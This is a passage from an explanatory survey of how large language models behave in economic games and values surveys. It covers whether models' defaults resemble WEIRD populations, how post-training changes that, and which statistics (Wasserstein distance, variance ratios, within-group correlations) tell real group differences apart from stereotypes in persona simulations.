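Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much of the highest feasible payoff each proposer gave up. They assumed that a human responder accepts offers of 25 percent or more and that an AI responder accepts offers that meet the minimum the same model had named. Playing for itself against an AI, GPT-5 mini gave up 8 percent of that payoff and Llama 3.3 gave up 96 percent. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for helpfulness makes models too generous, which fits Llama 3.3's offer of almost the entire pot. That explanation doesn't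 fit DeepSeek, which gave up 100 percent by offering too little when it advised a person facing an AI. It recommended offering about 10 percent but demanded more than that as the responder, so every offer would have failed.

### Cooperation and punishment over several rounds

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, most of which last several rounds. The models were about equally good at coordinating with a partner (success rates of 62 to 85 percent) and competed about equally hard in auctions and similar contests. They differed much more in ten games that pit self-interest against the group's interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where cooperation rates ran from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37 percent for people in prisoner's dilemmas, but the comparison is loose because those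 games last only a single round.

The models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen cheaper models played one another and a set of fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once per game. Most of the models respond to what the other player does, so the choice of opponents can affect their results. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, was responding to a defection in about half of its rounds, compared with 28 percent for Opus 4.6. This difference may explain part of the 32-point gap between them.

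Most of the divergence is real, however. The nine frontier models played against the same strategies, yet their cooperation rates ranged from 23.0 percent, for GPT-5.3, to 71.5 percent. After an opponent had just cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 percent.

The overall cooperation rate can hide differences in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten.

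Punishment is a harder test, because the model has to react to a threat. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024, played the public goods game from Herrmann and colleagues' sixteen-city study. In Teo's human comparison data, the chance to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20. In the models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

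Part of the contrast comes from how humans and models play without punishment. Human contributions fall by 0.91 tokens per round, while Qwen's rose slightly on average and the instruction-tuned models ended between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens, so punishment had less of a decline to prevent. But contributions still had room to rise, and with punishment they fell at every model size.

Three of the six model sizes also punished players more when they had contributed more. Students in Muscat showed a similar pattern, and punishment didn't raise contributions there either, so that failure alone doesn't distinguish the models from people. But the students were partly retaliating, and the models were not. Being punished in one round had almost no correlation with punishing in the next, and two of the three sizes already punished high contributors more in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

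Teo treats these targeting results as provisional because they changed with model size and with the word used for the punishment. The software also recorded any answer it couldn't parse as zero punishment. If that happened often, the threat in the simulation was weaker than it would have been under the models' actual answers, which could partly explain the missing effect.

### How the prompt can produce a default

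Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested whether small changes to the prompt alter a model's generosity. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and ran each one ten times on eight models, with eight system prompts. The models typically gave half the pot across all versions and system prompts. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little for most models. The long system prompt that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot made DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini noticeably more generous, while Anthropic's made no significant difference to any model.

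A default measured without a system prompt may therefore not hold in the product people use. The choice of unit also mattered for some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", a difference that no preference about sharing could explain. Each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so some of the erratic results may be errors in that conversion.

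The answer format can matter more than a persona does. Wang and colleagues had four models make five decisions in the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games and a risk task, first choosing a number freely and then picking from a menu of 21 options. The menu significantly changed the average in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision (55 percent), while adding a persona did so in 36 percent of the cases they tested. A researcher who compares a persona's multiple-choice answers with open-ended answers given without a persona could easily mistake the effect of the menu for an effect of the persona.

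These percentages count statistically significant changes, which are not necessarily large. GPT-4o gave exactly 50 dollars out of 100 in all 100 dictator games, and when answers vary that little, a shift of a dollar or two can be significant. Wang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.05 for GPT-4o's decisions, 0.03 for DeepSeek V3's and 0.22 for the smaller Llama's, compared with 0.23 for human decisions on the same scale.

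Raising the temperature doesn't reproduce the variety found in people. Teo found that it spread Qwen's answers more widely around a single peak, whereas people fall into several types. Teo also measured the distance between the model and human distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was between about 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size.

### One default or several

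Models have several defaults, and the clearest evidence comes from single models that play different games. GPT-4o gave half in the dictator game. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a player that generous also has an α above 1/2 and should refuse any ultimatum offer below 25 dollars out of 100, but GPT-4o said every time that it would accept 1 dollar. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave away more than half in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games but cooperated only 8.3 percent of the time in Affonso's study. Gemma 3 27B never gave anything in the Federal Reserve's dictator game but offered half of 10 dollars to another AI in the ultimatum game. Fear of rejection could explain the difference in Gemma's play, but not the other two.

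Cooperation also varies by developer and generation. Affonso calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation. Anthropic's four frontier models fall within 2.5 percentage points of one another, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 percent. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative across generations, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, rising from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 for Gemini 3, but its Pro models fell from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1.

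Some patterns hold across studies. An even split is the most common answer when a prompt describes a plain dictator game, at least among models from 2023 to 2025. GPT-5 mini made the lowest ultimatum offers in the Chicago study and was the second least cooperative model in Affonso's, so one model version can be consistently selfish across games and laboratories.

The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. One release can move a cooperation rate by 20 points, so a tester who wants to know a later model's default has to measure it.

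## Finding which people, if any, the default resembles

A measured default is a distribution of choices in one game. To find the people it resembles, a researcher compares it with the choices people in many societies made in the same game. Comparing averages is easiest, but two averages can match even when no individual choices do.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose a model always gives 50 out of 100 in the dictator game. In population A, half the people give 50 and half give 10. In population B, half give 40 and half give 60, so the model matches B's average exactly. The model is 10 away from every member of B. It is 0 away from half of A and 40 away from the other half, for an average distance of 20. The model is therefore closer to B on both measures, even though nobody in B gives 50 and half the people in A do.

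These averages of 10 and 20 are *Wasserstein distances*. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread along the scale from 0 to 100, the Wasserstein distance is the shortest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. For whole-number choices it equals

Σ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) and *G*(*x*) are the shares of choices at or below *x* in the two distributions. Unlike the average distance from a single answer, this formula also works when the model's answers vary.

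The model's distance from a group of people is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart human groups are from each other. A and B are 20 apart on average, because making them match means moving the people at 10 to 40 and those at 50 to 60. The model is therefore as far from A as B is. Small samples also add some distance, since two groups of ten people from the same village will rarely make identical choices.

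In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) turn the distance into a score by dividing it by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. The model above scores 0.9 with B and 0.8 with A. Both scores look high, so the differences between populations are more informative than the scores.

Some researchers instead ask how common a model's answer is among people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues in which, averaged across games, a random model answer was more common among people than a random human answer. This can happen because the model's answers vary less than people's. If 60 percent of people give 50 and 40 percent give 10, a model that always gives 50 matches 60 percent of people, while a random person's answer matches an average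 of only 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). Similarly, GPT-4o passed what Wang and colleagues call a Turing test in every game, although in the dictator game it always gave exactly half, significantly more than people did on average.

### The evidence for a WEIRD default

One common answer is that the default resembles people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. This answer became popular with *Which Humans?* (2023), in which Atari, Xue and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT (GPT-3.5, according to *Measuring the Machine*, 2026) the questions of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They collected 1,000 answers per question and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

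GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that includes Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Atari and colleagues also correlated GPT's answers with the average human answers in each nation. This correlation tended to be lower in nations more culturally distant from the United States (r = −0.70 across the 49 nations with the necessary data).

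GPT's answers resembled those of WEIRD people on other tasks too. In one, it had to say which two of three things belong together. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, or hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. WEIRD people favour the first kind of pairing, and GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

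GPT's nearest neighbours are WEIRD nations, but its answers aren't typical of people there. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to its main dimensions of variation, GPT was an outlier among all the human populations on the third and fourth dimensions.

Later surveys mostly find a similar lean. Liu and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5, on 144 questions in 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1's similarity score was 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. It was not especially close to China, even though its developer is Chinese. The scores for Slovakia and Mongolia were surprisingly high.

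Some countries are close to the world average, so any moderate set of answers will seem to resemble them. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored the average human distribution against each country. This average was closer than DeepSeek-R1 to Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, so the model's closeness to them was not unusual. The model was still closer than the average to some developed countries, and farther from most others. One weakness of this study is that the models wrote a percentage for each answer option instead of answering repeatedly. A model may treat that task as predicting a poll rather than giving its own answer.

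*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models were asked to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell in the Catholic European zone of a standard map of cultural values. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgments with survey data and also found that they matched WEIRD countries best.

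The WEIRD lean also appears in a model that never writes text. JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) had it answer a 24-question values survey with no persona, as 12 Saudi personas, and as 12 matching American ones. On a line from the average American persona (0) to the average Saudi persona (1), its answers without a persona fell at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic.

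In English, JEV's default is closer to its American personas than to its Saudi ones, but not close to either. The two sets of personas are 100.3 points apart, so the default's position of 0.08 puts it about 8 points from the American personas along the line between them. It is also 61.0 points off that line, which makes its total distance from the American personas √(8² + 61²), or about 61.5 points, compared with 111.0 from the Saudi ones. The positions leave out the distance off the line, which is why they make the default look almost American. These distances are from JEV's simulated Americans and Saudis, not from real people. Asseri and Asseri could not compare the default with people directly because the survey's scores include constants that nobody has published for the human samples.

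### What the games show

All of this evidence comes from surveys and other psychological tasks, not economic games, so the claim that models play games like WEIRD people is an inference. No published study appears to rank countries by how closely their players match a model without a persona. The model-human comparisons listed in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) use published averages, unspecified human players or pooled data from 88,595 people on MobLab, a platform for running economic experiments. Such comparisons can show that a model is more generous than people overall, but not which country it is closest to.

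The published averages allow a rough check, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the gap between their averages. In the fifteen populations of Henrich's second round, average dictator offers ranged from 26 to 47 percent. A model that always gives half is therefore at least 3 points from each population and at least 24 points from the least generous. Offers tended to be higher in the more market-integrated populations, which fits the WEIRD answer, but half is more than the average offer in any of the fifteen.

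The closest population also changes with the game, whereas a model with the social preferences of one society should stay near that society across games. GPT-4o is closest to the most generous of those populations when it plays the dictator. But it is willing to accept 1 dollar out of 100 as an ultimatum responder, which makes it more like the Tsimane, who refused nothing, than like students. In Wang and colleagues' study, Llama and Qwen also set significantly lower minimum offers than people did.

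### The evidence for an assistant's norm

Alternatively, the default may be a norm for how an assistant should behave, one that no human population follows. Such a default would be unusually fair and uniform.

The evidence that models are unusually fair is mixed. Many models from 2023 to 2025 split the pot evenly in a plain dictator game. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 mini were far less generous in the games described earlier, so if there is an assistant's norm, developers don't all instil the same one.

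The evidence is stronger that models' responses vary less than people's. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's game decisions was less than a quarter of the human figure. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* also reports that models' survey answers were much more concentrated than people's. This counts against a literal reading of the WEIRD answer, because Americans and Germans disagree a great deal among themselves.

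In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert and colleagues found that models gave strongly biased answers with little variance on each topic, and that the direction of the bias varied randomly from topic to topic. If models had the opinions of one population, the bias should favour that population on every topic. Atari and colleagues, however, found a fairly steady pattern across six groups of questions, with GPT especially close to WEIRD nations on politics. The two findings conflict, but both are compatible with a default that leans WEIRD on average and matches no population closely.

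*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tracked how one model's answers lost variety during training. The model answered as short personas built from real respondents in twelve countries, and Ziaei compared the standard deviation of its answers with that of the human answers. For the Llama 3.1 70B base model, the standard deviation was 1.22 times the human one. The first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers, cut this ratio to 0.59 while raising accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. After later stages, the ratio was 0.64 and then 0.60. Ziaei measured persona answers rather than defaults, but varied personas should make answers more varied, which makes the low ratios after post-training more surprising.

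### Psych-201 and the source of the default

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of how post-training affects how human-like models are, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. The experiments cover learning, memory, reasoning, risky choice, moral judgment and economic games, including the large public goods experiment by Alsobay and colleagues.

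Binz and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on transcripts from a held-out test set of participants. They measured the probability each model assigned to each response that a participant actually made. The score is the *negative log-likelihood*, minus the logarithm of that probability, so lower is better.

This score penalizes a model for giving low probability to choices that only some people make. Suppose half of all dictators give 5 dollars and half give nothing. A model that assigns each choice a probability of 50 percent scores 0.69 on average. A model that assigns 99 percent to giving 5 dollars and 1 percent to giving nothing scores 0.01 on the first group and 4.61 on the second, for an average of 2.31.

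Post-training made predictions worse in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the change as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The average *d* was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. These effects are below 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, but they were consistent across model sizes and families. The best predictor overall was the Qwen2.5-72B base model. Its average score of 1.557 means that it typically gave a probability of about 21 percent to what the person actually did.

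Overconfidence alone can't explain this result, because accuracy fell too. If post-training only made models overconfident, their probabilities would be off, but their most likely answer would still be right as often as before. Post-training must therefore also change which answer the model gives the highest probability.

The gap between base and instruction-tuned models also grew with each generation of Qwen:

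| Generation | Average gap (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Because the base models became better at predicting people over the same period, the gap could widen without newer assistants being less human-like than older ones. The wider gap means that post-training removes more of what the base model has learned about people.

The gap appeared in every domain and was largest in reasoning and in experiments on language. Telling a model the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details barely helped, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. But further training can make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model that researchers had trained on an earlier collection of such experiments, predicted people better after that training, even on new tasks, with an average improvement of 0.28. The problem is therefore what developers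 currently train assistants to do rather than further training in general.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model's predictions correlated better with the human choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games played only once, the post-trained model's predictions correlated better in 57 of 71. The same switch occurred within the longer games. In bargaining, the post-trained model did better in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, and the base model did better from the second round on, by 82 to 4.

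Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models how people *should* behave, which predicts actual behaviour well until players start to retaliate and return favours. This seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every domain. The studies score models differently, which may explain part of the conflict. A model can achieve a high correlation by identifying the more popular choices, even if its probabilities are far too extreme, but negative log-likelihood penalises such probabilities severely.

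The evidence doesn't show that post-training also causes the even split in the dictator game. "How people should behave" can mean what others approve of or what game theory recommends. In the one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues measured the second and found that post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic solution. In the dictator game, game theory recommends that a selfish player give nothing, while others approve of giving half. Both studies also tested how well models predict people, not what the models themselves choose.

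The results suggest that the default comes from both the training text and post-training. Atari and colleagues attribute the WEIRD lean to training text that mostly comes from WEIRD people. Post-training then removes much of the variety in the answers and shifts some of the most likely ones. To find out where the even split comes from, researchers would need to run the same dictator game on a base model and its post-trained version. They can do this with open-weight models, but usually not with the leading commercial ones, whose base versions are not public.

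### Changing only the language of the prompt

If models learned different norms from text in different languages, translating the prompt should change how they play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play repeated games in English and Vietnamese. In each round of the public goods game, three copies of a model each decided whether to contribute 10 or keep it. Cooperation tended to be lower in Vietnamese, by as much as 29 percentage points when the prompt told the players to be cooperative. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, while Mistral cooperated about equally in both languages. When the prompt told the players to be selfish, almost none contributed in either language.

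These are not defaults, because the prompts gave the players a personality. The study's main text and appendix also contradict each other about the effect of language. Huynh and colleagues used a classifier to match each model's moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to known strategies. In the main text, they report that Arabic and Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional defection. In the appendix, they attribute the most defection to English and the most unconditional *cooperation* to Vietnamese, and offer a cultural explanation for each.

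A larger study by many of the same researchers gives a reason to distrust such explanations. For *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games with five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. Cooperation still changed, by an amount that depended strongly on the language.

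But the prompts were not exact translations. All of them listed the outcomes as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese versions told the player to maximize a reward. A model that followed this literally would pick the option with the larger numbers, which in this game is the cooperative one. It would then seem more cooperative in Arabic because of the wording error, not because of anything it had learned about Arabic speakers. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts and don't interpret the differences as cultural.

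Language effects are also small or inconsistent in other tests. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models played the ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one version of the prompt, the second player's earnings differed significantly between languages but the first player's did not.

Surveys give the best evidence that the language of a prompt can move a model's answers towards those of the people who speak it. In Liu and colleagues' study, when the model had no persona, asking in Chinese instead of English raised the average match with China from 0.812 to 0.837, and asking in German raised the match with Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. Across all settings, including those with personas, using the local language improved the match in more than 82 percent of cases.

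Other studies don't find a clear effect of this kind. JEV's default was closer to its Saudi personas in Arabic than in English (87.5 points away instead of 111.0), but it was also closer to its American ones (54.5 instead of 61.5), and its position on the line between them did not move towards the Saudi end. Vicario and colleagues found that a model's moral judgments varied with language but did not preserve the differences between nations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested advice on personal dilemmas. Switching to the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4's. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) reports that models' choices about risk were further from those of people in Nanjing and Hong Kong when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English.

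The researchers could make that last comparison because they had answers from people in both cities. Huynh and colleagues had no human players, so even with a perfect translation they could not have shown whether their models play more like Vietnamese people when the prompt is in Vietnamese.

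## Telling real differences from stereotypes: the statistics to compute

A persona can move a model's answers towards a country's average without making them better at predicting individual residents' answers. Researchers need several statistics to evaluate a persona, because a simulation can do well on one and fail on another.

An invented example shows how they are related. Countries A and B have equal populations, and each person decides what percentage of a sum to give away. People give 40 percent on average in A and 20 percent in B, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each country. Each country's average is 10 points from the overall average of 30, so the variance between countries is 10² = 100. The variance within each country is 20² = 400. The total variance is 500, so country explains 100/500, or 20 percent, of the human variance.

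A researcher writes a persona for each of these people and has a model answer for them. The personas from A give 45 on average and those from B give 15, with a standard deviation of 5 in each country. Country explains 225/250, or 90 percent, of the variance in the model's answers. Suppose also that the variation in the model's answers within each country is unrelated to how generous the real people are.

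### Averages, distributions and individuals

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) distinguish three levels of success. A simulation has *item-mean fidelity* if its average answer to a question matches the average human answer (the item mean). It has *distributional fidelity* if its answers also have the same spread and shape as the human answers. It has *individual fidelity* if each simulated person also departs from the average as the matched real person does.

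The model in the example has item-mean fidelity because its overall average is exactly 30. It lacks distributional fidelity because its overall standard deviation is 15.8 instead of 22.4, and its answers form two tight clusters where the human answers overlap a great deal. The model is also off by 5 points in each country, which the overall average doesn't show, so it is worth checking every level of fidelity for each group as well as for the whole sample.

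Matching the distribution of answers doesn't guarantee matching individuals either. If the real answers were shuffled among people in the same country, each country would keep its exact average, spread and shape, but almost everyone would have a compatriot's answer. A pollster interested in country-level results would lose nothing, but someone who wanted to know what one particular person gives would learn only what people in her country tend to give.

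Most studies that use language models in place of human subjects test only averages. Of the 52 empirical papers Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 tested only item means, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers. None of those 6 checked whether the model predicted answers better than using the item mean for everyone.

### The size of the gap and the variety around it

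The simplest test of a group difference is to divide the simulated gap by the real one. Here that is 30/20 = 1.5, so the model exaggerates the difference by half. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the model understates the difference, and a negative ratio means it gets the direction wrong. The ratio is unreliable when the real gap is close to zero, because even a small simulated gap then produces a large ratio. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) therefore also counts spurious splits, where the share of people at the high end of a scale differs by at most 10 percentage points between real groups but by at least 25 between simulated ones.

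The second ratio is the simulated standard deviation within a group divided by the human one, or 5/20 = 0.25. Over the whole sample, the ratio would be 0.71, which hides much of the shortfall because the exaggerated gap between groups makes up for some of the missing variation within them. If the personas in the two countries averaged 52 and 8, the overall standard deviation would match the human one almost exactly, and country would explain 95 percent of the model's variance.

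A model can produce too little variety within groups without exaggerating the differences between them. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B understated the differences between groups and still produced too little variety within them.

From here on, a *stereotype* means a simulated group difference that is exaggerated, in the wrong direction, or accompanied by too little variation within groups. The model in the example stereotypes A and B by exaggerating the gap between them and making people from the same country too alike.

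*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) uses a related term, *over-determination*, to mean that the persona explains far more of the model's answers than the same attributes explain of real people's answers. Real people who share a profile would answer differently from one another, while the model gives the answer typical of the profile. Chen and colleagues measure over-determination by subtracting the human share of explained variance from the model's, which here gives 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. For answers with no natural order, they make the same comparison with Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories.

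The share of variance that a persona explains can rise because the gap between groups grew or because variety within them shrank. Suchecki and Florès therefore also divide the variance that the persona explains by the total human variance. In the example this gives 225/500 = 0.45, compared with 0.20 for people, so the wider gap makes the variance explained by country 2.25 times as large as it should be. The model's total variance is also half the human total, which doubles the ratio of the model's share to the human share, from 2.25 to 4.5.

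Noise in human answers lowers the share of variance that any attribute can explain, as it did in the Global Preference Survey, but it is very unlikely to account for a difference this large. For country to explain 90 percent of the stable human variance, that stable variance could be only about 111 (100/0.9), and the other 78 percent of the total would have to be noise. Suchecki and Florès ran a similar check on European survey data and found that noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variance in a typical question.

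A researcher can also change only one attribute of a persona and measure how far the answers move. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) did this with profiles of Lithuanian employees. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, while the real groups differed by 0.46. But real managers also differ from other employees in age, education and much else, so changing only the job should arguably move the answers by less than 0.46.

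### Predicting a person rather than a country

None of these ratios uses the link between a persona and the real person behind it. The usual way to test that link is to correlate simulated answers with real ones. Across everyone in A and B, the covariance is 10 × 15 = 150, because the real country averages lie 10 from the centre and the simulated ones 15. The correlation is

150 / √(500 × 250) ≈ 0.42.

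The pooled correlation of 0.42, which would please many social scientists, comes entirely from the difference between countries A and B, because the correlation inside each country is zero. The shuffled human answers match each country's distribution of answers perfectly, yet they correlate only 0.20 with the real individuals' answers. A researcher who chose the simulation with the higher pooled correlation would therefore pick the stereotype. Subtracting each group's own average from the real and simulated answers before correlating them fixes this problem.

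The correlation should also be computed across people for each question, not across questions for each person. Suppose people average 30 on one question and 90 on another. A model that gives those answers for everybody will correlate well with nearly every individual across such questions, even though it can't tell any two people apart. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason the correlations in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* are much lower than those in an earlier study.

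Accuracy scores have a similar weakness. Peng and colleagues score accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale, and on their questions random answers scored 0.629. They also give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations based on demographics alone might predict 3 for both, while simulations with more personal detail might predict 3 and 5. Both pairs of predictions are off by one point per person, so their accuracy is the same, but only the second pair ranks the two people correctly.

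Another test is to shuffle the simulated answers among participants and score the fit again. If the fit depends on matching each answer to the right person, it should drop sharply. Ahn and colleagues shuffled one model's predictions 10,000 times among all the participants in each study. The squared correlation with people's departures from the item mean fell from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent.

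This rules out a lucky match but not a stereotype. In the example, shuffling predictions across both countries would reduce the squared correlation from 0.18 to about zero, because half the people in A would receive an answer meant for B. Shuffling only within each country would leave it at about 0.18. The test therefore has to shuffle predictions within the group whose stereotype is suspected.

With a dozen attributes, hardly anyone shares a complete profile, so there is nobody to swap with. The researcher can instead fit a plain regression to other people's real answers, using the same attributes that the persona contains, and compare its predictions with the language model's. Chen and colleagues use half of their human respondents to build such baselines and the other half to score them. One baseline is a lookup table of the most common answer for each demographic profile.

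In the example, the regression predicts 40 for A and 20 for B, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 20.0. Predicting the item mean for everyone gives 22.4, and the persona model gives 21.2. The persona model therefore contains real information about the two countries, but it loses some accuracy by exaggerating the difference between them.

This comparison favours the regression, which is fitted to other people's answers to the same question, answers the model has not been given. Ahn and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a reference for how much the attributes can reveal, not as a rival. A model that loses to it can still be useful for a question that nobody has yet asked real people, but the loss means that the persona has not captured anything individual beyond what the attributes alone reveal.

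### How much of an answer anyone could predict

An earlier section split an answer into a group average, a stable departure and noise. To test personas, it helps to start from the item mean and split the stable part in two:

answer = item mean + the person's general tendency + the person's stable tendency on that item + noise

Suppose Wanjiru, the Kenyan schoolteacher, gives 45 percent when the average is 30. Of the extra 15 points, she might give 4 because she answers most questions on the high side, 8 because she is always especially generous in this game, and 3 because she is in a good mood.

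When people answer the same questions twice, the correlation between their two sets of answers, after subtracting each question's mean, gives the stable share of the variance. Part of that share is each person's general tendency, which shows up in her average across questions, and the rest is specific to particular questions. Ahn and colleagues applied this to 49 questions that about 2,000 Americans had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. General tendencies made up 6.4 percent of the variance, stable tendencies on particular questions 54.8 percent, and noise 38.8 percent. The shares could be quite different for economic games, but if they are similar, a persona that conveys only how generous someone is in general will miss most of what is stable in her choices.

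Both stable tendencies in this split include country differences, so a model can explain some of the stable variance by stereotyping. This is another reason to subtract group averages first.

Asking the same people twice also gives an upper limit on how well any model can predict their answers. Suppose the people in A and B play again and their two answers correlate 0.5 within each country. Then 200 of the 400 units of variance within a country are stable, so no model can explain more than half of that variance, and the correlation between its predictions and the answers within a country can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. The table compares several ways of predicting everyone's answer under this assumption.

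| Prediction for each person | Gap ratio | Spread ratio inside countries | Variance explained by country | Correlation, everyone | Correlation inside countries | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |
| Country average | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.45 | – | 20.0 |
| Persona model | 1.5 | 0.25 | 90% | 0.42 | 0 | 21.2 |
| A random compatriot's real answer | 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 28.3 |
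| The same person's earlier answer | 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 20.0 |
| The person's exact stable tendency | 1 | 0.71 | 33% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 14.1 |

A person's own earlier answer has the same typical error as her country's average, because it includes noise from the earlier occasion. So human consistency is a useful benchmark, but a very good model could in principle exceed it. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses the agreement between people's answers two weeks apart as this benchmark.

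Predicting everyone's stable tendency perfectly would still give a spread ratio of only 0.71, because the predictions leave out the noise. A ratio below 1 is therefore normal if the model's task is to predict individuals, though 0.25 is far too low to explain this way. If the task is to produce a realistic population, the ratio should be close to 1. Adding random noise would raise the ratio without adding any information about individuals. For example, widening the persona model's spread from 5 to 20 would fix the spread ratio, but the pooled correlation would fall from 0.42 to 0.27 and the correlation within each country would still be zero.

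### Is an accurate average still a stereotype?

One might object that the working definition lets too much through. Suppose a model learns the true averages and the true spread, and gives simulated citizens of A answers that vary around 40 exactly as real ones do. By the definition, it does not stereotype. But if an assistant assumes that a user from A wants to give away 40 percent, it has judged her by her nationality, and it doesn't help her that the average is correct. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped, a random person from B gives more than a random person from A about a quarter of the time. (Under the persona model, this would happen about once in 90,000 pairs.)

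The average can still be useful. If we know only a person's country, guessing its average of 40 gives the smallest expected squared error. Ignoring the country and guessing 30 would raise the typical error from 20.0 to 22.4, and guessing a random compatriot's answer would raise it to 28.3. Never using group averages would make predictions worse for most people in the group.

But the prediction is off by 40 points every time for someone in A who always gives nothing, while it is nearly right for a typical person there. The person who gives nothing could also have stated her preference if asked. The objection is therefore strongest when a system acts on one person's behalf and could easily find out more about her, and weakest when a researcher only wants to forecast total donations in A.

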